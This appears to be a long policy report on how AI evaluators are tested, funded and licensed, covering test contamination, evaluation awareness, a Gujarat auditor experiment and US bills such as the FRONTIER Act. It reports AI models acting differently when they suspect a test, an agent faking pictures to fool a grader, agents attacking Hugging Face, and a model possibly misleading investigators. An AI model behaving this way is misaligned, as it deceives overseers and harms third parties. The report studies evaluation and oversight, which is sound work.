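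Laboratories that measure mass can also share an error. An aluminium kilogram takes up more space than a steel one, so air supports it slightly more, and it seems about 290 milligrams too light when compared with a steel standard in ordinary air. Laboratories that all ignored this would agree with one another and all be wrong. They can calculate the correction from the densities of the air and the two metals, but evaluators have no equivalent formula for b.

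A proficiency test might even fail the best evaluator. Suppose a model's true cheating rate is 30%, but the reference value is 10%, give or take 4 points. An evaluator with more realistic tasks reports 25%, give or take 6. Its score is 15 / √(6² + 4²) ≈ 2.1, well outside the limit of 1, although its result is much closer to the true rate than the reference value is.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved better. They disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of the test. Having more laboratories repeat the same tests would not settle this disagreement.

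Discarding the runs in which a model considers that it may be in a test does not help much either. If an evaluator discarded 96% of 500 runs, only 20 would remain. For a behaviour that appears in 10% of runs, the standard error would rise from 1.3 to 6.7 percentage points. The remaining runs would also be unusual, since something about them kept the model from suspecting a test.

The most direct way to estimate b is to compare test results with real use. OpenAI runs fixed tests and also monitors its models during training and internal use, so it could look for the same behaviour in the test results and the monitoring records. Outside evaluators seldom have such records. The comparison also works only for behaviour common enough to appear in them, so it would not work for serious attacks if they are rare.

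### Questions that reach the training data

Test questions can enter a model's training data when a developer copies them deliberately or collects internet text that contains them. Researchers call this contamination. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) notes that developers sometimes train models to a benchmark, and compares this to teaching a student for the SAT.

A simple formula shows the effect. If a model can really solve a share p of the questions and has also memorised the answers to a share c, chosen without regard to difficulty, its score is

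p + c(1 − p)

A model that can solve half the questions and has memorised a fifth of them scores 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 60%. Every laboratory that uses those questions will get about 60%, so contamination is another error that laboratories cannot detect by comparing their results.

Recent evidence about the size of the effect in frontier models is mostly indirect. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro's weak performance on the secret PortBench could mean that the public science questions were contaminated, or that the model is worse at rewriting software.

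Comparing matched public and withheld questions gives a cleaner measurement, but a small test can miss a lot of memorisation. With 300 questions of each kind and a model that solves about half of them, a gap of less than 8 points could be due to chance. By the formula above, the model could have memorised 16% of the public questions without producing a larger gap. With 3,000 of each, that share falls to about 5%.

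*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can do real freelance work. To prevent contamination, it keeps 230 of its 240 projects private. The project descriptions do not appear in web searches, but some of the finished work is online, so the researchers block certain websites to stop agents from looking up answers during the test. The ten public projects are too few to show whether a developer has trained on them. At the best models' current scores, a 30-point gap between public and private projects could still be due to chance.

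Even if some test questions are withheld, a developer can train a model on thousands of similar ones. Scores on the public and withheld halves would then rise together, so comparing them would not reveal the training. The higher scores would be accurate if the training also made the model better at real hacking, but would overstate the danger if it mainly taught the model how practice exercises usually work.

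A test also becomes less secret with use, because every run on a developer's own servers gives the developer a chance to see the questions. Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting audit criteria from gaming and letting auditors define their own measures. For a reference test, this would mean retiring questions after a limited number of runs and replacing them with new ones, which may be easier or harder than the originals.

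### Tests that become too easy

A government test would also need new tasks because models improve. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR said it would need more hard tasks to establish one by testing alone. Its evaluation of Mythos 5.2, published in November, relied mainly on one demanding task, together with answers from a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher (METR, 2026).

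When a model passes nearly every task in a test, its score gives only a lower bound on its ability. If a model passed all 38 tasks in a set of equal difficulty, an evaluator could be 95% confident that its true pass rate was above about 92%. The result would not distinguish a model that could barely manage the tasks from one that found them trivial.

The Remote Labor Index was almost too hard for models at first. Its projects take a professional a median of 11.5 hours, and a project counts as a success only if human graders judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 the best score was 16.1%, and in November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Models have not outgrown this test yet, but it became only moderately hard in 13 months.

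The test setup, as well as better models, contributed to the rise. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that in July a second agent criticised each piece of work like a demanding client, and the first agent revised it. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the same results, adds that the leading model, Fable 5, could spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for the others. Fable 5 also completed only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls interrupted the evaluation. Counting the missing projects as failures would lower its score to 14.6%, still the highest.

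Models can outgrow a grader as well as a set of tasks. The Center for AI Safety, which helped create the index, tried replacing its human graders with AI ones that it had calibrated on older models. These graders ranked newer models in roughly the right order but gave them scores about two and a half to three times too high. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of a 3D object, and a grader had to open the 3D file to notice. A laboratory that updated its tasks but kept an old AI grader could therefore report progress that had not happened.

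### Linking a new test to an old one

An organiser can link two tests by running the same model on both, as CAISI does for its combined scale. The simplest method uses the Rasch model, which psychologists developed for exams:

P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(ability − difficulty)</sup>)

This is the simple model from NIST AI 800-3, rearranged to give P, the chance that an AI model passes a task. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of passing by about 2.7. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose all the tasks in one test are equally difficult.

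A reference model scores 50% on the old test, which means that its ability equals the old test's difficulty. Call both of them zero. The same model scores 27% on the new test. Since

ln(0.27 / 0.73) ≈ −1.0

its ability is about one unit below the new test's difficulty, so the new test is about one unit harder. Now a stronger model scores 50% on the new test. Its ability must be about 1, and its expected score on the old test is

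1 / (1 + e<sup>−1</sup>) ≈ 0.73, or 73%

A regulator that had set a threshold of 73% on the old test could therefore use 50% on the new one.

Each link adds uncertainty, as each calibration does in a chain of weighings. With 200 tasks in each test and one reference model, the standard uncertainty of the link is about 0.21 units. At 95% confidence, the 73% could be anywhere from about 64% to 81%. After four replacements, the uncertainty on the scale would be about 0.43 units, double that of a single link. Someone would also have to keep a record of every link.

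Progress on the Remote Labor Index also looks different on the Rasch scale. The figures below treat all the projects as equally difficult and include the effect of changes to the harness.

| Date | Best score | Ability minus difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | −3.7 |
| July 2026 | 16.1% | −1.7 |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | −0.4 |

The score rose by about 14 points in the first period and 25 in the second, but ability rose by about 2.0 units and then 1.3. The second rise is larger in points because a given gain in ability changes the score most when the score is near 50%. Another gain in ability as large as the two combined would take the best score to about 95%. Human graders agree with one another just over 94% of the time, so at that level their disagreements could hide real differences between models.

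A test measures ability most precisely in the middle of its range. With 230 equally difficult projects, the standard error of a model's estimated ability is about 0.42 units at a score of 2.5%, but only 0.13 at 41.3%. An organiser should therefore link a new test to the old one while the reference model still fails a fair number of the old tasks.

### Where the link fails

The Rasch model assumes that one number describes an AI model's ability. If this were true, the distance between two AI models would be the same on every test, apart from chance. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview don't fit this assumption. The two are about 0.2 Rasch units apart on the GPQA-Diamond science questions, 1.1 on the hacking challenges and 1.7 on PortBench. The difference between the first and last figures is more than three times its standard error. Faulty questions or contamination could have narrowed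 the gap on the science questions, but either would also make it unreliable to link scores between tests.

Suppose the new test is 1.0 unit harder than the old one when measured with one reference model, but only 0.4 units harder when measured with a model from another developer. A score of 50% on the new test would then correspond to 73% on the old test using the first model, and 60% using the second. This is a form of the commutability problem, because the result depends on which model is used for the comparison. An organiser should run several models of different kinds on both tests and include the spread in the link's uncertainty. If the results differ widely, starting a new scale would be better.

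Contamination of the old test makes the new one look harder than it is. If the reference model's 50% includes 10 points from memorised answers, its real score is 40%, and the new test is only about 0.6 units harder. The stronger model's 50% would then correspond to 64% on a clean version of the old test, rather than 73%.

In programming, an organiser can place new tasks on the scale fairly well by recording how long they take people, because longer tasks also tend to be harder for AI. 新智元 reports that this pattern did not hold on the Remote Labor Index. High scores on other tests also don't guarantee success at real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither of the two models at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index met Epoch's standard for employees. Real work may simply be harder, which a link between the two scales can account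 for, but Epoch would have to test the models on both kinds of task to find out.

### Uncertainty or an invalid result

A laboratory that knows the size of a bias can correct the result and add the uncertainty of the correction. Evaluators can often handle outgrown tests this way. For a score of 60% on 200 tasks, the choice of tasks gives a standard uncertainty of 3.5 points. A link like the one above contributes about 5 points, and the two combine to about 6. If the model has passed nearly everything and no harder test exists, the evaluator can report the score as a minimum. That would show that a model had crossed a low threshold, but not that it was below a high one.

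If a public test is contaminated, the evaluator can use the withheld questions instead and accept a larger uncertainty because there are fewer of them. If no questions were withheld, the size of the error is unknown. The score would still describe the model's performance on the public questions, but any claim about its wider ability would be invalid. A certificate based on withheld questions should lapse if they leak.

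Evaluation awareness invalidates a claim about how a model behaves in ordinary use, unless someone can compare the test with records of that use. A larger margin of error would not help, because nobody knows how large to make it. If a model misbehaved in 2% of test runs and considered that it might be in a test in 96% of them, the evaluator could report both figures but could not claim that the model misbehaves 2% of the time in ordinary use. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is much weaker evidence that it is safe.

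## Does accreditation make a paid evaluator independent?

An honest evaluator could make any of the errors discussed so far. But a firm paid to test AI models may also be tempted to report what its client wants to hear, because the client can hire someone else next time. Accreditation mostly checks whether the firm can measure properly, and does much less to counter this temptation.

### What the laboratory standard requires

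ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to be impartial. NIST's *Impartiality*, a glossary entry for forensic laboratories, gives the standard's definition, "presence of objectivity". A note explains that this means conflicts of interest do not exist or "are resolved so as not to adversely ..." the laboratory's work. A laboratory may therefore have a conflict of interest if it resolves it. ISO/IEC 17025 takes the definition from a standard for bodies that certify management systems, but removes "independence" from that standard's list of words that help to convey impartiality.

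ACCREDIA (2022), Italy's accreditation body, quotes the rule that a laboratory "shall not allow commercial, financial or other pressures to compromise impartiality". The laboratory must also keep looking for risks to its impartiality, including those from its relationships. If it finds one, it must be able to show how it eliminates or minimises the risk, according to European Accreditation's *Question on impartiality*.

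Accreditation does not stop clients from choosing and paying their laboratories, as makers of voting machines and cryptographic modules do. Manufacturers can even use their own in-house laboratories, which NIST includes among those that NVLAP accredits. Under an older NIST checklist, the parent company's production, marketing and finance departments should not adversely influence the laboratory's compliance. If NVLAP set up a programme for AI evaluators on its usual terms, OpenAI's own testing team could apply for accreditation.

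Suppose an outside evaluator earns 60% of its income from one developer. It records this as a risk and requires every report to be approved by a scientist who never deals with the developer. An accreditation assessor might well accept that arrangement, but the developer could still switch to another evaluator after a bad result.

Proficiency tests don't solve this problem either. An evaluator knows when it is taking one and has good reason to do its best, so a pass shows that it can measure accurately, not that it will do so for a paying client. NVLAP's own inspections have a better safeguard, because NVLAP chooses the assessors even though the laboratory pays for the visit.

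### An experiment with pollution auditors

The strongest evidence on auditors' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year randomised trial at 473 plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

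The auditors already held certificates from the regulator and had to renew them every two years. Team members needed relevant degrees, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. An auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate. Yet plants reported paying an average of only 24,000 rupees (about $480 at the time) for an audit, when a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

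The researchers put about half of the plants under a new system. They assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central pool. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, the fee also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

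| | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Average fee | 24,000 rupees, from the plant | 45,000 rupees, from the pool |
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat checks for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

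Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat checks found that 59% did. The new system greatly reduced false reporting but did not end it, since auditors still reported far more readings just below the limit than the colleges found.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one. These firms knew how to measure pollution and would probably have passed a proficiency test, but they reported differently when the plant chose and paid them.

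The plants also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, although the share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator seldom took severe action against a plant that was slightly over the limit, but when its inspectors found readings more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases. More honest reports probably reduced pollution because the worst polluters expected the regulator to act on what the reports showed.

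Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without checks, a randomly assigned auditor could still take the fee and skip the measurements. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the checks.

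The regulator later adopted much of the new system. 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes, reports that random assignment, preset fees and rechecks by academic auditors began in January 2015. Whether the effect lasts is less certain, because the trial covered only two years and the people doing the rechecks could eventually start colluding with the auditors.

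### What carries over to AI

The trial is a warning against relying on accreditation alone, because Gujarat had qualified auditors, compulsory rotation and penalties for false reports, and auditors still falsely reported nearly a third of the readings as compliant. It does not show that AI evaluators falsify results. Gujarat's audits were cheap and routine, and the regulator trusted them so little that its review was mostly a formality. But a developer that commissions an evaluation to convince a sceptical customer or government has to hire an evaluator that the customer or government will believe.

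Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation may work better in markets with only a few auditors, but they add that recent American history suggests it is not enough without regulatory oversight. If the law began to require AI audits, developers would also have more reason to look for the most lenient evaluator allowed, because they would need a passing report.

Random assignment would be harder to arrange for AI. In the first year of the trial, 42 audit firms worked in the two regions, and their work was fairly standard. Far fewer organisations can test frontier models, and their skills differ. A random draw among three evaluators accredited to test models' hacking ability would still prevent a developer from picking its favourite, but each new evaluator would need time to learn the developer's systems. For markets where auditors need this kind of start-up time, Duflo and colleagues suggest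 assigning them for longer than a year.

In one respect, measurements are easier to repeat on an AI model than at a factory. A factory's emissions vary from day to day, and the typical repeat visit took place ten days after the audit. A developer can preserve the exact model version an evaluator tested, so CAISI could run the same tasks on it weeks later.

However, a scheme for AI would have to check a larger share of audits because there would be fewer of them. If each audit has a 20% chance of a repeat check, the chance that an auditor who falsifies n audits escapes every check is

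(1 − 0.20)<sup>n</sup>

An auditor who falsified 15 audits would escape detection 4% of the time, but one who falsified four would escape 41% of the time. The checkers would have to repeat about 55% of audits to reduce that 41% to 4%.

An AI evaluator can also favour a client without reporting a false number. It might leave out an awkward question, spend only a day searching for a way past the safeguards, or understate a worrying result. Rerunning the tasks would not reveal these choices, so a second team would have to read the transcripts and decide whether the first had looked hard enough.

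### How evaluators are funded now

METR's head, Elizabeth Barnes, writes in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it has not accepted payment from frontier AI companies for running evaluations, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. It relies on donations, and its fundraising page says it cannot accept any from employees of those companies. But it depends on the companies for access to their models. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude should not count as auditing, partly because confidentiality agreements left it with no right to tell outsiders what it found.

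In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's inquiry that summer depended on OpenAI's permission. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the inquiry had used about $400,000 in credits that OpenAI provided free.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms the figure and describes the terms. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no fee and used the credits to have an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, analyse about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long for people to read in full.

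OpenAI had considerable control over the inquiry. It set the dates METR could examine, and the two organisations agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked METR to add. They agreed not to assess how well the safeguards had worked or whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. METR could ask for more data, and OpenAI supplied some, but the investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, although METR says every redaction important to its conclusions is noted there.

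The free credits are probably the smaller problem, since they covered the cost of the work and gave METR no profit. METR's need for good relations with developers is harder to remove. Its investigators write that they knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their main conclusions. Disclosing this pressure was good practice, but a ban on fees would not have relieved it.

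Depending on OpenAI's model was also a problem because GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents. METR could not rule out that it misled the investigators. More money might not have solved this, since OpenAI would have had to let another company's model read its confidential transcripts.

Before this inquiry began, METR had proposed broader ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to lead or review such inquiries, run the models involved and analyse their training data. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed existing audit systems in other fields, such as finance and health care, and found that all of them gave auditors some way to get confidential information, such as a right to enter premises or inspect records.

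Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) notes that the EU's code of practice calls on developers of models that could pose systemic risks to let external evaluators test them free of charge. Under a binding rule like that, an evaluator would not have to treat the $400,000 in credits as a favour.

### A clearinghouse for audits

In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists published a proposal that resembles the Gujarat reform. Congress would create a federal Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse to accredit AI auditors against minimum standards and oversee their work. Companies that opted in would pay fees to support the auditors, and the clearinghouse, not the developer, would choose the auditor for each audit.

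This would weaken the link between an auditor's findings and its future income, which accreditation leaves in place. It could also help new evaluators find work, because they would not have to win over a developer first. The clearinghouse could draw at random from the evaluators accredited for a particular kind of test, and let developers object if there is a conflict of interest, as laboratories can with NVLAP's assessors. The results from Gujarat suggest it should also pay for repeat checks.

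Letting companies opt in is the weakest part of the plan. A developer that expected a bad report could stay out, and one that disliked its first report could stop paying. Even in Gujarat, where audits were compulsory, about 30% of plants filed no report in a typical year, and the researchers saw signs that the dirtiest plants were among them. A voluntary pool might therefore produce honest reports about the developers that need the least oversight.

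The cost should not be a serious obstacle. The midpoint of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a limited audit is $450,000, so ten audits a year would cost $4.5 million. If the clearinghouse repeated all ten in full, the total would be $9 million, or $1.5 million for each of six developers.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a similar fund but warns that money alone is not enough. It also calls for profession-wide rules and for checks such as the "four-eyes principle", which requires a second person to approve important decisions.

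### Should the developer choose, or the government test?

The main alternative is to let developers keep choosing their evaluators, with stricter rules on conflicts of interest, as some bills propose. A developer can then hire the people who best understand its model and start as soon as they are free. It may also cooperate more with an evaluator it trusts. METR's inquiry began with two planned days at OpenAI, which then invited the team back twice to look at more data.

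Gujarat's rules on rotation and false reports show that such rules can achieve little when the client still chooses the auditor. They would be more likely to work in AI if they covered more than money. Raji and colleagues describe how HireVue, a maker of hiring software, controlled the publication of an audit it had commissioned from a consultancy, which led to conflicting accounts of the findings. A useful rule would prevent the developer from narrowing the evaluator's questions or editing its conclusions, and require the developer to explain publicly why it had replaced an evaluator.

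Supporters of private evaluators argue, as Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* does, that the government cannot keep up with AI by itself. But government testers do not need a developer's business, and they can use classified information that private firms may not see. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research centre for this work at the Commerce Department. The centre could compete with industry for staff and would be independent of commercial interests.

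A government tester can still miss problems. Raji and colleagues point out that NIST's regular tests of face recognition software did not measure differences between demographic groups until 2019. Outside researchers had to draw attention to the problem. NIST then found that the software could be up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. If CAISI were the only tester, it could miss problems for just as long.

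Political pressure is the more serious risk. In 2026, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports. An administration might also want good results for American companies or bad ones for a company it disliked. The Federation of American Scientists argues that two Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies' ability to provide neutral technical oversight. *Loper Bright* ended courts' deference to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the President's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission.

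The same argument counts against a federal clearinghouse, because officials could pressure it to assign a friendly auditor to one company and a hostile one to another. A public lottery would make this interference easy to see. Officials could still decide which auditors to accredit, so the clearinghouse would also have to publish its reasons and let rejected applicants appeal.

For legally required audits, having a clearinghouse assign the auditors seems better than either alternative on its own, provided developers cannot opt out. CAISI could repeat some of the tests, which would expose a lenient auditor, and the private auditors' published results would make it harder for officials to bury or distort CAISI's results. Developers could still hire whomever they liked for voluntary work. The law would also have to guarantee access, because an auditor chosen by lottery and paid from a pool would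 still learn little if the developer decided what the auditor could see.

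## How do current laws, bills and standards approve AI evaluators?

In the United States, a frontier developer can hire almost anyone to audit its models. Several laws, bills and standards would change this, but none of the AI schemes in the table requires an evaluator to compare its results with a government test. The last row shows NVLAP's system for comparison.

| Scheme | Who approves the evaluator | On what evidence | Comparison with a government test | What ends approval |
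|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026: licensed verifiers | A new official in the Commerce Department | The applicant's own plan, staff qualifications and independence | Not required | Obsolete methods, failed models and four other grounds |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026: annual audit | Nobody; the developer chooses | "Demonstrated competence" | Not required | There is no approval to lose |
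| California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | The state's Attorney General | The applicant's own plan | Not required | Obsolete methods, harm from a certified model and other grounds |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Nobody; the developer chooses | Not defined | Not required | There is no approval to lose |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | An accreditation body such as ANAB | An assessment of the certifier's competence and impartiality | Not required | The accreditation body withdraws accreditation |
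| NVLAP calibration laboratories | NVLAP | Documents, a visit and proficiency tests | Yes, through calibrations and proficiency tests | Failure to keep meeting the requirements |

### A licence under the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the FRONTIER Act sets out the most detailed scheme for how the government might license private evaluators. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July. Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when its current term ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

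The bill's strictest rules apply to "very large" frontier developers. A developer falls in this group if it has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and, over the previous three years, has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each of these developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

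To get a licence, an organisation would submit a plan. As the U.S. House of Representatives bill describes it, the plan must cover

- the benchmarks, metrics and other methods the applicant would use;
- how it would recommend corrections and check that the developer made them;
- how it would keep its methods up to date;
- its subcontractors, and the technical qualifications of everyone doing the work.

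The Under Secretary would then have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

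To license an IVO, the Under Secretary would have to predict from its plan that its clients will end up with acceptably safe models. That is a much harder judgment than NVLAP's assessors have to make, since they can watch a laboratory at work. An IVO can recommend improvements but does not control what the developer does, so no plan could ensure that the models will be acceptably safe.

The definition also depends on a model's benefits. Two models might get the same score on a hacking test, yet an IVO could accept the more useful one and reject the other. A laboratory could measure the score, but someone would still have to decide how much benefit justifies the risk.

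The bill does not mention visits to applicants, trial evaluations or proficiency tests. The Under Secretary could add practical tests through regulations, because the bill allows any rules that the licensing system reasonably needs. The bill also provides for panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks, who would advise on granting and revoking licences.

The scheme could take a long time to start. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the duty to hire an IVO would begin up to a year after the first IVO with room for a client was licensed. If that licence came nine months after the law passed, a developer could wait until month 21 to hire an IVO, and the first report might not arrive until month 27. If no applicant met the standard, the duty would never begin.

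### Reports and corrections

An IVO would set its own reporting schedule, with a report due at least every six months. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.

| Latest day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Under Secretary and the developer receive the report |
| 14 | The developer tells the IVO how it has responded or will respond to the recommended corrections |
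| 21 | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether the response is adequate |
| 30 | The developer sends the Under Secretary its own account, including that opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report |

Sending the report to both at once would stop a developer from softening it before the government saw it. The developer could still redact the public copy to protect trade secrets or security, but it would have to describe and justify what it removed. The Under Secretary could review a redaction that seemed too broad.

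The bill would also give IVOs a right to access the records, staff and systems they reasonably need, which METR did not have in its inquiry at OpenAI. An IVO would have to report any important limit on its access.

An IVO could give part of the work to a specialist such as METR or Apollo Research, which apparently wouldn't need its own licence. The specialist would have to meet the same rules on qualifications, confidentiality and conflicts of interest as the IVO, which would remain responsible for the whole assessment.

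One weakness is that an IVO would partly review its own advice. It would recommend corrections, judge the developer's response and then assess the developer again within six months. NVLAP avoids this by telling a laboratory what is wrong and leaving it to find the cause and fix the problem. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, similarly argues that an AI audit firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the safeguards it is examining.

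### How an IVO could lose its licence

The July bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence on findings that include a misleading plan, a serious failure to follow the plan, a loss of independence, and a failure to meet the IVO's other duties. An IVO would also lose its licence if advances in technology made its methods obsolete.

The most unusual ground on which an IVO could lose its licence is that a model it verified failed to reach the acceptable level of mitigation. To keep its licence, the IVO would have to show that it reported the weakness and recommended an adequate correction, and that the model failed because the developer did not make the correction.

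Suppose an IVO examines the filters meant to stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon, and the filters later prove inadequate.

| What the IVO did | What the developer did | Result for the IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the weakness | Nothing | Loses its licence |
| Reported it but recommended too small a change | Made the change | Loses its licence |
| Reported it and recommended an adequate change | Did not make the change | Keeps its licence |
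| Reported it and recommended an adequate change | Made the change, but the filters failed because of a second weakness that the IVO had missed | Loses its licence |

The bill makes no exception for a weakness that nobody could have found with the methods available at the time. This gives an IVO a strong reason to look hard for weaknesses, which might counteract its wish to please a paying client. But it also gives the IVO a reason to report every conceivable weakness and recommend a correction for each, and a developer might have trouble telling which of 200 recommendations mattered.

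The main penalty an IVO would face is losing its licence. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, per day, for developers that break the rules on verification, but none for IVOs. It also protects licensed IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. The only exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, which the person suing would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Evaluators need some protection, because few could risk a lawsuit over a billion-dollar disaster, but this much would give a careless evaluator little reason to fear a court.

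### Does the bill require a government test?

The July bill does not name CAISI or NIST, and it does not require an IVO to run a government test or compare its results with one.

An earlier draft from June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would have brought licensing and testing closer together. It covered CAISI and independent verification in the same title. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the draft would have written CAISI into law and had it license the IVOs. Because CAISI would also have run tests, it could easily have asked applicants to try some of them. In July the sponsors gave the licensing power to the new Under Secretary instead.

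The July bill could still support a comparison, because it requires the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for assessments, and these could include a common set of tasks. CAISI could supply the tasks, since it is part of NIST, which is in the same department as the Under Secretary.

The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". A different IVO could carry it out, repeating some of the first one's work. This would resemble the repeat checks in Gujarat, but it would compare private evaluators with each other, and they might make the same errors.

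The third provision would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Before the Secretary makes a formal finding, the department must assess the model using any relevant methods the Secretary has published. The bill therefore allows for the possibility that the government might have its own test methods. It would require the department to use them to judge a dangerous model, but not to check the IVOs.

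### An annual audit without a licence

The July bill would also require a separate audit for a larger group of companies. It covers frontier model developers that, over three years, have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Very large developers would need this audit as well as an IVO.

Each year an outside auditor would report whether the developer had followed its own published safety framework. The auditor would need "demonstrated competence", including experience working with technical experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not make payment depend on the result.

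Nobody would approve the auditor in advance, so the developer would be the first to decide whether its auditor was competent. The audit report would have to name the staff involved, describe the methods and disclose conflicts of interest, and the developer would have to publish a redacted copy within 30 days. Readers could then judge the auditor's competence, if the redacted copy kept enough of this information.

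Asking less of this auditor makes some sense, because checking whether a company ran the tests it promised is easier than deciding whether those tests were good enough. But a company could pass the audit by faithfully following a weak framework. The IVO is supposed to judge whether the framework is adequate, and only very large developers would need one.

The House would also have Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, report every year on the market for IVOs. They would count the licensed IVOs, judge whether there were enough, and look for threats to their independence. These reports could give early warning of a shortage like the one among voting-machine laboratories.

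### The revised bill and its competitors

Hashim and colleagues reported in December that the revised FRONTIER Act still relies on IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the July bill, had not formally joined the revised one but was still in talks with its sponsor, Lori Trahan. The revised bill would have a Commerce Department regulator set up a system of evaluations for advanced AI. That regulator might supply the common tests the July bill lacks.

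Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses IVOs, but it would require the government to approve an advanced model before the developer could release it. The SAFE AI Act would instead have government evaluators test models inside the companies, against standards that the government sets.

These bills differ on who should do the testing. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would test frontier models itself, so it would have less need to accredit outside evaluators. Under the other two, the government's knowledge of most models would depend on how well private evaluators work.

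### Illinois and California

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. *A view from DC*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the licensed IVOs in the June federal draft as a dramatic expansion of the Illinois idea. This suggests that Illinois doesn't license the auditors it requires.

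California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, was an early version of the scheme in the FRONTIER Act. Under the bill, the state's Attorney General would approve private bodies to certify AI models, based on plans the bodies wrote themselves. Developers would not have to use these bodies, but a developer whose model was certified could use the certificate as a defence if sued over an injury or property damage the model caused. The Attorney General could withdraw approval if a body's methods became obsolete or a model it had certified caused significant harm.

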